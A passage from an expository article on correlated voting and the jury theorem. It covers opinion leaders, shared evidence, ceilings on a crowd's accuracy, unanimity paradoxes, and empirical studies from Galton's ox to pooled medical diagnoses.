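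The formula gives this infinitely large crowd an effective size of 25 votes. The crowd's majority is correct only 60% of the time, whereas a majority of 25 independent votes at competence 0.6 would be correct about 85% of the time.

In both groups, the share of correct votes has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.098. With 25 independent votes, the share follows a rough bell shape around 0.6 and falls below one half about 15% of the time. With the leader, the share is always near 0.68 or near 0.48, and it falls just below one half 40% of the time. A majority vote depends only on which side of one half the share falls on, so two groups with the same mean and variance can have very different error rates.

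The effective number can also be too pessimistic. At *r* = 0.16, just under the threshold, the correlation is 0.0256 and the effective number is 39. Thirty-nine independent votes would be right about 90% of the time, but the endless crowd is right every time, since a mistaken leader leaves the correct answer with 50.4% of the vote. (Such a thin lead becomes reliable only with tens of thousands of followers.)

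A small correlation between votes guarantees little about the accuracy of a large crowd's majority. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a wrong majority to *V*/(*V* + (*p* − ½)²), where *V* is the variance of the share of correct votes. At *p* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.04, this bound guarantees only that an infinitely large crowd is right at least 51% of the time. The crowd may be right 100% of the time if its competence varies from question to question with the same variance but never falls below one half. The sources' average accuracy and pairwise correlation are therefore not enough to determine whether a very large panel would be barely better than a coin toss or practically infallible.

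Karge turns the copying threshold into a limit on the correlation. For a leader and followers with competence 0.6 and two answers, the crowd still converges on the truth if ρ is below 1/36, or about 0.028. This limit assumes that a single leader causes the correlation. If the leader's competence differs from that of the followers, ρ is no longer *r*², and a value below 1/36 no longer guarantees convergence on the truth. With the 90% leader, ρ is only about 0.016, but the crowd still follows all the leader's mistakes. Karge's limit for unequal competence accounts for the leader's accuracy and correctly gives no guarantee here.

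### A majority that is evidence against itself

In the original example, the endless crowd's votes contain enough information to identify the right answer every time. Call the answers A and B. If A is correct, it gets 68% of the votes when the leader backs it and 48% when the leader backs B. If B is correct, A gets 52% when the leader backs A and 32% when the leader backs B. These four shares are all different, so each one reveals which answer is correct. Someone who sees A win with 52% should conclude that B is correct, because A gets that share only when the leader wrongly backs it.

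Pivato notes that Shapley and Grofman showed in 1984 that, under certain patterns of correlation, the most reliable rule is one in which an answer can lose by gaining votes. Here, A should be accepted with 48% of the vote and rejected with 52%. Few people could use such a rule in practice, because it requires thousands of voters to tell 48% from 52%, as well as accurate values of *p* and *r*. At *r* = 0.1, the correct answer still gets 54% when the leader is mistaken, and the rule would reject it.

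### Influence that spreads from voter to voter

Krishna Ladha and Sven Berg studied correlated votes in the 1990s. In 1992, Ladha showed that the majority still does better than a single voter if the average correlation between voters is below a certain limit. This limit gets stricter as the group grows. Both later modelled influence as drawing balls from an urn.

Let an urn hold 6 balls marked "right" and 4 marked "wrong". The first voter draws a ball and votes accordingly. There are three natural ways to go on:

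| What happens to the drawn ball | Correlation | Accuracy of three voters |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out | −0.11 | 0.667 |
| It goes back | 0 | 0.648 |
| It goes back with another of the same kind | 0.09 | 0.636 |

In every row, each voter has a competence of 0.6 if we don't know how the others voted. The last row is a Pólya urn, in which every vote makes the next voter more likely to vote the same way. A run of early mistakes can fill the urn with "wrong" balls, and the group may never recover. Berg and Ladha found that the majority in a Pólya urn beats a single voter but doesn't approach certainty as the group grows. With this urn, the majority's accuracy approaches 74.6%.

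A larger urn of the same kind, starting with 15 "right" balls and 10 "wrong" ones, again gives a competence of 0.6, with a correlation of 1/26, or just under 0.04. An endless crowd is then right about 85% of the time, close to what the effective number predicts. The prediction works here because early votes push the share of right votes up or down by varying amounts, so its distribution is close to a bell shape. No single event splits the crowd's behaviour in two, as the opinion leader's vote does. Imitation among many people can therefore do much less damage than an equally strong correlation from one person.

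### Larger juries and fixed correlations

*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) takes the correlation between votes as given, without modelling its cause. For three voters with competence 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, Kaniovski calculates that the majority's accuracy can be anything from 0.70 to 0.90. Three independent voters with the same competence would reach 0.844, so a positive correlation can even make the majority more accurate.

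At the lower extreme, all three voters are right 55% of the time, exactly two are right 15% of the time, and exactly one is right the remaining 30%. At the upper extreme, all three are right 45% of the time, exactly two are right 45% of the time, and all three are wrong the remaining 10%. The voters make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the majority is wrong less often in the second because its wrong majorities are all unanimous, and the third wrong vote doesn't change a result that two had already decided.

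To get a definite answer, one has to assume something about how voters err in threes, fours and larger sets. Kaniovski first assumes that all these higher-order correlations are zero. A positive pairwise correlation then always lowers the accuracy of a competent jury, and adding members to such a jury can do harm up to a certain size and good beyond it. For example, at competence 0.75 and correlation 0.22, Kaniovski's formula gives these accuracies:

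| Jurors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.780 |

The losses and the recovery are both tiny here, so in practice a jury of three was already about as good as one of nine. The finding also can't be extended to large crowds with a fixed correlation, because the assumption about higher-order correlations is mathematically possible only if the pairwise correlation is at most about 2/(*N* − 1). For a jury of a thousand, that limit is about 0.002. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the opinion-leader table, in which adding voters first helps and then harms.

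Another assumption is that the probabilities of the possible voting patterns are as close to those of independent voters as the correlation allows. Kaniovski proves that, under this assumption, correlation does not affect the accuracy of a simple majority if the voters are equally competent. Kaniovski concludes that we can learn little from a table of pairwise correlations about how much the majority's accuracy depends on correlation.

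### Errors that offset each other

Negative correlation means that when one source is wrong, another is more likely to be right. Suppose three voters are each right two thirds of the time, and exactly one of them errs on every question. The correlation between each pair is then −½, and the majority is always right. The majority of three independent voters with the same competence would be right 74% of the time.

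No larger group can have so strong a negative correlation between every pair. The variance of the share can't be negative, so a common ρ can't be below −1/(*N* − 1). For example, if Ana and Ben always disagree on questions with two answers, anyone else must agree with one of them each time. But even a slight negative correlation between every pair can make a large group's vote much steadier, because there are many pairs.

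Pivato concludes that epistemic democracy can't have too much anticorrelation, and suggests encouraging it through cognitive diversity, a free press (an argument that goes back to Ladha) and adversarial trials. Opposing political parties may also help, although correlation within each party might outweigh the benefit of the opposition between them. Pivato gives no measurements of how much negative correlation such institutions create. The suggestions also depend on voters being right more often than wrong. If our three voters were each right only one third of the time, with exactly one of them right on every question, the majority would always be wrong.

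### Correlation that fades as the group grows

Real sources rarely have the same correlation with everyone else. Pivato's theorem requires only that the average covariance between different voters approach zero as the group grows. To see why this is enough, let *v* be the average variance of a vote and *c* the average covariance over all pairs. The variance of the share is then

*v*/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*c*.

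If *c* approaches zero, so does the expression, and the share ends up near its expected value. Pivato also requires each voter's expected vote to point to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, this means that each voter's competence must exceed one half by some fixed margin. The result covers majority and plurality votes, medians, averages and several ranking rules.

This condition permits a lot of copying among acquaintances. Suppose each of a million voters has a correlation of 0.5 with 100 friends and none with anyone else. The variance of the vote total is 51 times what it would be under independence, which leaves about 19,600 effective votes. At competence 0.6, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a correct majority at least 99.8% of the time. If the same million people instead all copy one leader a fifth of the time, the correlation between any two of them is weaker, but because everyone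 shares it, they have only 25 effective votes and the inequality guarantees almost nothing.

More generally, Pivato proves that if voters are correlated only with their neighbours in a social network, the jury theorem still holds as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. Networks with a few extremely well-connected members can meet this condition, but a network in which any two people are linked with some fixed probability can't, because the average number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population. Discussion before the vote is also harmless in the limit if no participant has too much influence.

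The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a single leader and *r* = 0.1, the average covariance stays at 0.0024 as the crowd grows, yet the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1.

### Does a copied belief count as evidence?

Philosophers have discussed a related problem from the position of a listener. If one expert makes a claim and many people repeat it, should their number make the listener more confident? Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, proposes a test for whether a second believer adds anything. Suppose X believes a claim, and then we learn that Y believes it too. Y's belief is further evidence only if

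P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false).

A disciple who accepts whatever a guru says fails the test, because both probabilities are 1, so even a thousand such disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own statement.

Most copying is less complete. A follower with *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2 agrees with the leader 68% of the time when the leader is right and 52% of the time when the leader is wrong. The follower's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 68/52, or about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for an independent believer with the same *p*. So each of these followers passes Goldman's test, even though a majority vote among infinitely many of them is no more reliable than the leader. The vote does badly because it doesn't adjust for how much agreement the leader's influence would produce even if the leader were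 wrong.

David Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, replies that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose an unfamiliar expert is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. The listener should give the expert's claim a 70% chance of being true. Suppose also that a follower adopts the views of 80% of good experts and 20% of poor ones. If the listener learns that this follower has adopted the expert's view, the chance should rise to 82%, even though the follower has no independent opinion about the claim. This seems right, and it is compatible with Goldman's inequality. The follower satisfies the inequality as long as the listener is unsure how good the expert is, but the follower's choice adds no evidence once the listener knows.

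Jennifer Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, argues that people who depend on a source can still think for themselves by watching for signs that the source is unreliable or has made a mistake. Suppose a follower accepts every true claim but catches one false claim in five. The follower's acceptance of a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1/0.8 = 1.25. If ten such followers catch mistakes independently and all accept a claim from a source that is right 60% of the time, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 93%. If all ten would catch exactly the same mistakes, it rises only to 65%, the same as with one follower.

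## Proofs about shared causes and misleading questions

Votes can be correlated even if nobody copies anybody. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. The government keeps them from talking to each other, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. They may also share a false theory, for example that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) hardly move together. Even weather that gives people headaches would make their errors correlated, although it has nothing to do with recessions.

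A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it can't remove a cause that acts on many voters at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of such causes are shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. The correlation they produce is usually positive, as it was for Ana and Ben.

The correct answer can be a common cause. Suppose jurors recognise guilt 90% of the time but innocence only 60% of the time, and half of all defendants are guilty. A juror is then right 75% of the time, but 78% of the time when another juror is right, because the other juror's success makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and jurors judge guilty defendants more accurately.

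The remedy comes from a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If events coincide more often than chance allows and none of them affects another, they have common causes and become independent once we hold those causes fixed. For Ana and Ben, holding the question fixed was enough.

### One body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, apply this principle to a trial. Jurors all interpret the same evidence, and the law typically forbids them to use any other, so adding a juror adds no new evidence. Condorcet's premises might hold if each juror had seen the crime scene from a different angle, because each new juror would then bring new evidence.

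In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. They imagine an ideal reader who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without knowing the truth. Even this reader is sometimes wrong because the evidence is misleading, for example if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Each juror agrees with the ideal reader with probability *p*, which is above one half, and jurors are independent given the evidence.

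Let *t* be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and let *P*(*n*) be the accuracy of *n* independent voters with competence *p*. If *p* and *t* are the same for guilty and innocent defendants, the majority is right with probability

*t* *P*(*n*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *P*(*n*)).

The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it, so that the two errors cancel. With *p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.9, a single juror is right 66% of the time and the majority of an eleven-member jury is right 84% of the time. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%, the value of *t*, because adding jurors makes the majority less likely to misread the evidence but doesn't make the evidence itself more reliable.

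This also limits how sure we can be after a unanimous vote. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and twelve jurors with *p* = 0.7 all vote to convict. Under Condorcet's premises, the odds of guilt would be about 26,000 to 1. In the model of Dietrich and List, they are just under 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%. A court that requires a 95% probability of guilt could not convict this defendant even if ten million jurors all voted to convict. It would need evidence that points to guilt at least 19 times as often for guilty defendants as for innocent ones.

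The model assumes, in the jury's favor, that most jurors would read any body of evidence correctly. The economists might not meet this condition. An ideal reader might have seen the danger in the 2007 figures, while most economists missed it because of their theory about credit default swaps. A group that shares a false theory can do worse than its evidence allows, however large the group is.

### Holding the common causes fixed

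A more general result, the Conditional Jury Theorem, lets us choose what to hold fixed. Let *x* stand for any facts about the case, such as the correct answer, the evidence or the temperature of the room. The theorem has two premises:

- Given any value of *x*, the sources are right or wrong independently of each other.
- Given any value of *x*, every source has the same competence, and it is above one half.

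The majority's accuracy then rises with each pair of added sources and approaches 1. This follows because Condorcet's theorem applies for each value of *x*, and an average of rising accuracies also rises. If *x* contains no information, the result is Condorcet's theorem.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no way of understanding the probabilities justifies both premises at once. A survey chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann sets out the choices roughly as follows:

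| What we hold fixed | Independence | Competence above one half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

To make independence plausible, *x* has to include every common cause. But some values of *x* then describe very unlucky cases. The survey chapter's example is an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security-camera recording. Jurors will usually be wrong in trials of this type, even though they may be right in most trials. If we average over all trials instead, the competence assumption looks plausible again, but the votes are correlated because we no longer hold the type of trial fixed.

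The premises of competence and independence could both hold if there were no misleading circumstances, but few real decisions are like that. An argument for the wisdom of crowds can easily obscure this problem if its evidence of competence is an average over many questions but its case for independence is based on a single question.

### A ceiling below certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann still assume that sources are independent given their common causes, but they weaken the premise about competence. They allow specific competence to fall below one half on some questions, provided that it *tends to exceed* one half, meaning that for every positive ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as common as one of ½ − ε. For example, questions on which sources are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as questions on which they are right 30% of the time.

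Under these premises, their Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem states that adding two sources never makes the majority less accurate on average. As sources join without limit, the majority's accuracy approaches a *ceiling*:

ceiling = P(specific competence > ½) + ½ P(specific competence = ½).

The ceiling is the probability that circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. By the law of large numbers, as the crowd grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches one on questions where competence is above one half and zero where it is below. Where competence is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time.

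The claim about adding sources follows from the formula for adding two voters in Condorcet's theorem. The change in accuracy is *p* − *q* times a factor that depends on competence only through *pq*. The product *pq* is the same at competence ½ + ε and ½ − ε, but *p* − *q* is 2ε at the first and −2ε at the second. The gain on the favourable kind of question therefore equals the loss on the other kind, so overall accuracy rises or stays the same if the favourable kind is at least as common.

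The ceiling formula needs only independence given the circumstances, so it also applies to the crowd with an opinion leader, where the leader's opinion is the common cause. With a copying probability of 0.2, the followers' competence falls to 0.48 when the leader is wrong, so the ceiling is the leader's own accuracy, 60%. The tendency condition fails because competence is often 0.48 but never 0.52. That is why the crowd's accuracy could rise until it had about forty followers and then decline.

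### Two populations of questions

The ceiling can be above or below the accuracy of a single source. Consider two populations of yes-or-no questions, each with sources that are independent once we know the question:

- In population A, every source is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of the questions and 0.2 on the other 30%.
- In population B, every source is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

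General competence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 in A and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 in B. Because the sources are independent on each question, the covariance between two votes equals the variance of specific competence across questions, which is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.0756 in A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.0625 in B. Dividing by the variance of a single vote gives correlations of 0.0756/0.2356 ≈ 0.32 in A and 0.0625/0.2275 ≈ 0.27 in B.

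So the sources in B are more accurate and less correlated, and even the effective number of votes is slightly higher there (at most 3.6, compared with 3.1). Yet the majority does much better in A:

| Number of sources | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Population B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

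As the number of sources grows, the crowd's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which most sources are right, which is 70% in A and 50% in B. How often a source is right on misleading questions affects its own score but not the limiting crowd's, as long as it is right less than half the time. In B, a single source gets 40% of the misleading questions right, while the limiting crowd gets none.

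Three sources in B do slightly better than one, so a small trial could make pooling look useful just before it starts to reduce accuracy. Accuracy can also fall very slowly as the panel grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example like B, with competences of 0.99 and 0.49, in which one economist is right 74% of the time and an infinitely large panel is right 50% of the time. With 101 economists, the majority is still right about 71% of the time, because a competence of 0.49 is almost indistinguishable from a coin toss in a group of that size. Accuracy falls to 51% only with around ten thousand economists.

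More competent sources do not always make a crowd more accurate. In A, raising competence on the easier questions from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise a single source's accuracy to 0.725, but the crowd's ceiling would stay at 0.70, so pooling would now do harm in A too. In B, raising competence on the misleading questions from 0.4 to 0.51 would raise a single source's accuracy only to 0.705, but it would raise the crowd's ceiling from 0.50 to 1. Education therefore helps a very large electorate only if it changes what most people believe on some question.

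Discussion before a vote also gives people more evidence in common, so their votes become more correlated over many questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't threaten the independence of votes conditional on their common causes, and discussion usually makes people more competent. But it can spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people adopt the opinions they have already heard. To find out which of these happened, we would need to count the questions on which the majority changed from wrong to right and those on which it changed from right to wrong, rather than just measure the correlation before and after the discussion.

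Zhang and colleagues analysed the ideal case of a language model that has learned the mixture of its sources' answers. At temperature 1, such a model would score the same as a single source, 0.62 in population A and 0.65 in population B. Near temperature 0, it would score the same as the endless crowd, 0.70 in A and 0.50 in B. Lowering the temperature would therefore raise the model's score in A and reduce it in B.

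### More than two answers

When questions have several possible answers, the ceiling on a vote's accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most popular. This follows from applying List and Goodin's plurality theorem to each question separately. A question counts as half if the correct answer ties for first place with one other answer, and as a third if it ties with two.

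Suppose sources in B could choose among several answers and were still right 40% of the time on the harder questions. If the other 60% of their answers divide evenly between two wrong answers, the correct answer wins with 40% against 30% for each, so Canberra-style failures disappear and the ceiling is 1. If 50% choose one wrong answer and 10% another, the correct answer loses and the ceiling is 0.50, as before. If errors divide evenly on three fifths of the harder questions and concentrate on one wrong answer on the rest, the ceiling is 0.80. General competence is 0.65 in all three cases, and the correlation between one vote being right and another being right is 0.27, so predicting the ceiling also requires knowing which wrong answers people give.

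The ceiling also depends on how the question divides up the possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a climate panel that must judge whether the temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence may fit nearby figures equally well, so competent experts will tend to answer no. The same can happen with the hundred people who named the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. If we ask them whether Conan Doyle was the author, and they all vote in line with the name they wrote down, the majority answers no by 60 to 40, even though Conan Doyle easily wins when each name is counted separately. (In practice, some people would probably recognise his name.) When people share a misconception, as in the Sydney example, the group gets the wrong answer with either form of question.

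### When unanimity lowers confidence

By the margin formula, ten independent sources who each have a competence of 0.62 and all agree are right 99.3% of the time. Ten unanimous sources in population A have the same general competence but are right only 70% of the time. In A, each source answers an ordinary question correctly with probability 0.8 and a misleading one incorrectly with the same probability. Agreement is therefore equally likely on both kinds of question, and adding more agreeing sources cannot raise the probability that they are right above 70%.

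Agreement can even count against a conclusion. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a group made up of a suspect and several other people. In an experiment with a simulated crime, witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody, which gives an innocent suspect in a parade of six a 13.3% chance of being chosen.

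They then add a small probability, 1%, that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff give hints. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and *n* witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is *G*/(*G* + *I*), where

*G* = 0.99 × 0.52^*n* + 0.01 × 0.9^*n*

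*I* = 0.99 × 0.133^*n* + 0.01 × 0.9^*n*.

| Unanimous witnesses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of bias | 0.796 | 0.939 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| 1% chance of bias | 0.788 | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.585 | 0.519 |

Confidence in guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. The first few identifications mostly rule out the possibility that the suspect is innocent and the parade is fair. After that, each new one mainly raises the probability of bias, because a witness is 0.9/0.52 ≈ 1.7 times as likely to pick the suspect in a biased parade as to pick a guilty suspect in a fair one. The probability of bias grows from 1% to 9% after three witnesses and to 83% after ten. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten provide less evidence of guilt than three.

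Some disagreement would make the case stronger. If ten of the thirteen witnesses picked the suspect, the same calculation would give a 98% probability of guilt, compared with 52% if all thirteen did. Thirteen identifications out of thirteen are about 1,250 times as likely in a biased parade as in a fair one with a guilty suspect, but ten out of thirteen are only about twice as likely, which is far too little to outweigh the low initial probability of bias.

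Gunn and colleagues connect this with an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to condemn. The Talmud instead explains the rule by the need to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues assume that a judge votes to condemn 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but 95% of defendants, guilty or innocent, if the proceedings are biased. With a 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt is about 99% if 20 of the 23 judges vote to condemn, 79% if 22 do and 59% if all do. These figures are only illustrative, since the judges talked to each other and the 95% is an arbitrary choice. If they were right, the rule should also cover nearly unanimous votes, because 22 votes to condemn are already much weaker evidence than 20.

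Confidence falls in these examples because a fault produces agreement more readily than the truth does. It would not fall in population B, where each source gives the right answer 90% of the time on easy questions and the wrong one only 60% of the time on misleading ones. Ten unanimous sources in B are right 98% of the time, even though a large crowd's majority is right only half the time. Anyone who knew these figures could identify the right answer from the votes of a very large crowd by accepting a majority of 90% and rejecting one of 60%. In A, the winning answer gets 80% of the vote whether it is right or wrong, so no one can tell from the vote count which questions are misleading.

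Gunn and colleagues also assume that a fault destroys all the information in the evidence. They note that if faulty tests are only less accurate, confidence first falls towards one half as the fault becomes more likely, then rises towards certainty as the weaker evidence accumulates.

### Fresh evidence as an escape

The jury's accuracy has a ceiling below 1 partly because adding jurors doesn't add evidence. One might object that many questions aren't like trials, because each source can gather new evidence. Several doctors can each test a new sample from a patient for a virus, and several chemists can each run their own experiment on a liquid. If every result supports the truth with the same probability above one half, and the results are independent given the truth, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the number of results grows.

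The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this as perhaps the only possible case for an infallible limit, but doubts that the results would be independent. Something in the patient's body may make every virus test unreliable, and the acidity of the liquid may spoil every experiment. Suppose a virus test is right 80% of the time for 98% of patients, but only 30% of the time for the other 2%, whose blood interferes with it. A single test is right 79% of the time overall. Taking the majority result of many tests can raise this to at most 98%, because more samples won't make the majority right for patients whose blood interferes with the test.

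If a milder fault left the test right 55% of the time for those patients, the ceiling would still be 1, although it would take roughly 270 tests on such a patient for the majority to be right 95% of the time. So the objection succeeds if no common fault makes the evidence point the wrong way more often than the right way. This condition is less demanding than having no common faults, but it is hard to verify because repeated testing is least likely to reveal the rarest faults.

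Gunn and colleagues describe a computing example with almost ideal fresh evidence. Programs use the Rabin–Miller test to check whether a large number is prime, and a number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round. Its chance of passing 64 rounds should therefore be at most 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. But the rounds all run on the same computer, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that after the program has spent a month in ordinary memory, there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10^13 that an error has flipped one critical bit and made it accept every number. More rounds can't bring the risk below that figure. A simple check that detects single flipped bits, repeated ten times a second, would bring it down to about 2^−108.

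Using different kinds of evidence can help in the same way. If there were three kinds of virus test, and each usually gave the wrong result for 2% of patients, independently of the other two, a doctor could repeat each kind many times, take its majority result, and then take the majority of those three. The final result would be wrong only if at least two kinds failed on the same patient, which would happen for about 0.12% of patients, compared with 2% for a single kind.

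For many questions, nobody can produce fresh evidence at will. Voters in an election rely on a limited body of knowable facts, and a larger electorate adds more interpretations of those facts without adding to them. The evidence may not settle the question, in which case no group can be infallible. Logic fixes the answer to a mathematical conjecture, but mathematicians who vote on it may still all overlook the same difficulty. Someone who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has usually not made a new observation, so a million more such writers would not supply the fresh evidence that a group needs to approach infallibility as it grows.

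## Experiments with groups of people

At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton obtained the tickets, set aside a few illegible ones, and analysed the remaining 787 guesses in *Vox Populi* (1907). Their median, the middle guess in order of size, was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was wrong by less than 1%, while half of the guesses were wrong by more than about 37 pounds.

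Later writers sometimes exaggerate this result. For example, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* credits Galton with finding that the median was better than any individual's guess. That can't be true of 787 guesses, because the median of an odd number of guesses is one of the guesses. In Galton's table of percentiles, about a tenth of the guesses also fall between 1,188 and 1,207 pounds, and nearly all of those were closer to the truth than the median. So, as with the jelly beans, the crowd was much more accurate than the typical visitor but less accurate than the best ones.

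Conditions in Plymouth favoured pooling. Galton thought the fee had kept out jokers and the prizes had made people try. Many entrants were butchers and farmers, and they filled in separate tickets. Most importantly, their errors fell on both sides of the true weight. If the ox had looked much heavier than it was, the guesses would have shared a bias, and collecting more tickets would not have removed it.

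### Pooled diagnoses

Medical images allow a more demanding test, because researchers can grade each doctor on many cases and compare the pool with the best doctor. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, who had each judged the images alone. The researchers then formed groups of doctors on a computer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, they combined each group's judgments by two rules. One takes the diagnosis that most doctors gave, and the other takes the most confident doctor's diagnosis.

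Under both rules, the group did better than its best doctor when its members were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. Kurvers and colleagues explain this by counting how often the group overruled its best doctor and how often that doctor was right. Unequal accuracy had the same effect in the algebra for independent voters, where a source who was right 90% of the time did better alone than in a vote with two sources who were each right 60% of the time.

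*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine. Pooling improved both sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom readers identify) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom they clear). But groups of very unequal readers did worse than their best member. Pooling is still the sensible choice when nobody knows how good each reader is, because it beats the average reader.

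Improving sensitivity and specificity together is hard, because a radiologist who recalls more women for further tests finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found that groups reading mammograms caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists. This held for a majority vote and for two quorum rules, which recall a patient if enough radiologists recommend it. The groups also outperformed their best member, which is compatible with the other findings if the radiologists were similar enough in skill.

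These are mostly yes-or-no decisions, but a patient with unexplained symptoms could have any of hundreds of conditions, and doctors may describe the same one in different words. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023), also led by Kurvers, covers 1,333 such cases. Ten diagnosticians ranked possible diagnoses for each case, and software matched their wording to a standard medical vocabulary. One scoring rule gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place, and so on. Single diagnosticians were right in 46% of cases and pools of ten in 76%. Because wrong votes can be split among many conditions, the correct diagnosis can win with far less than half of the votes. The scoring rule also uses the doctors' second choices.

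### Intuitions that people share

The visitors in Plymouth and the doctors made mistakes that partly cancelled. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) studied a setting where mistakes did not cancel. American football fans wagered over $20,000 during a season on games with a point spread. A bet on the favourite won only if the favourite won by more than the spread. The researchers set the spreads too high, so the underdog was usually the better bet.

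The fans still chose the favourites more often, even when they knew that the spreads put favourites at a disadvantage. It is easy to see which team is stronger, and that intuition seems to persist when fans have to judge whether the team is strong enough to beat the spread. The bias grew over the season, so experience didn't help either.

However, when fans estimated the difference in points between the teams, their estimates were unbiased, and comparing them with the spread gave much better predictions. So the fans knew enough to avoid the mistake, but choosing between two teams led them to answer an easier question. A wrong majority therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the crowd is ignorant.

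Choosing the more confident person's answer gives little protection against a mistaken intuition that most people share. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people who had answered the same questions separately. Without any discussion between them, he took the more confident member's answer to each question. On questions that most people got right, this method did better than the more accurate member of the pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it did worse, because people who gave the popular wrong answer tended to be more confident.

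This result also limits when it helps to trust the most confident doctor. Doing so may work well on average, because most doctors read most images correctly, but it may reduce accuracy on images that fool most of them. The same could happen in a real discussion if the more confident person usually decides the answer.

### Seeing other people's answers

In the studies so far, people answered alone. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people learn about others' answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of a border or the number of certain crimes, five times per question. Between rounds, some students saw everyone's estimates, some saw the average, and a control group saw neither.

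Students who saw other students' answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's narrowed range, so the spread of answers became a worse guide to where the truth might lie.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities, showed them the average answer of their contacts, and let them revise. In decentralised networks, where everybody had the same number of contacts, the group's estimate became more accurate as people's answers became more similar. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to all the others, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse.

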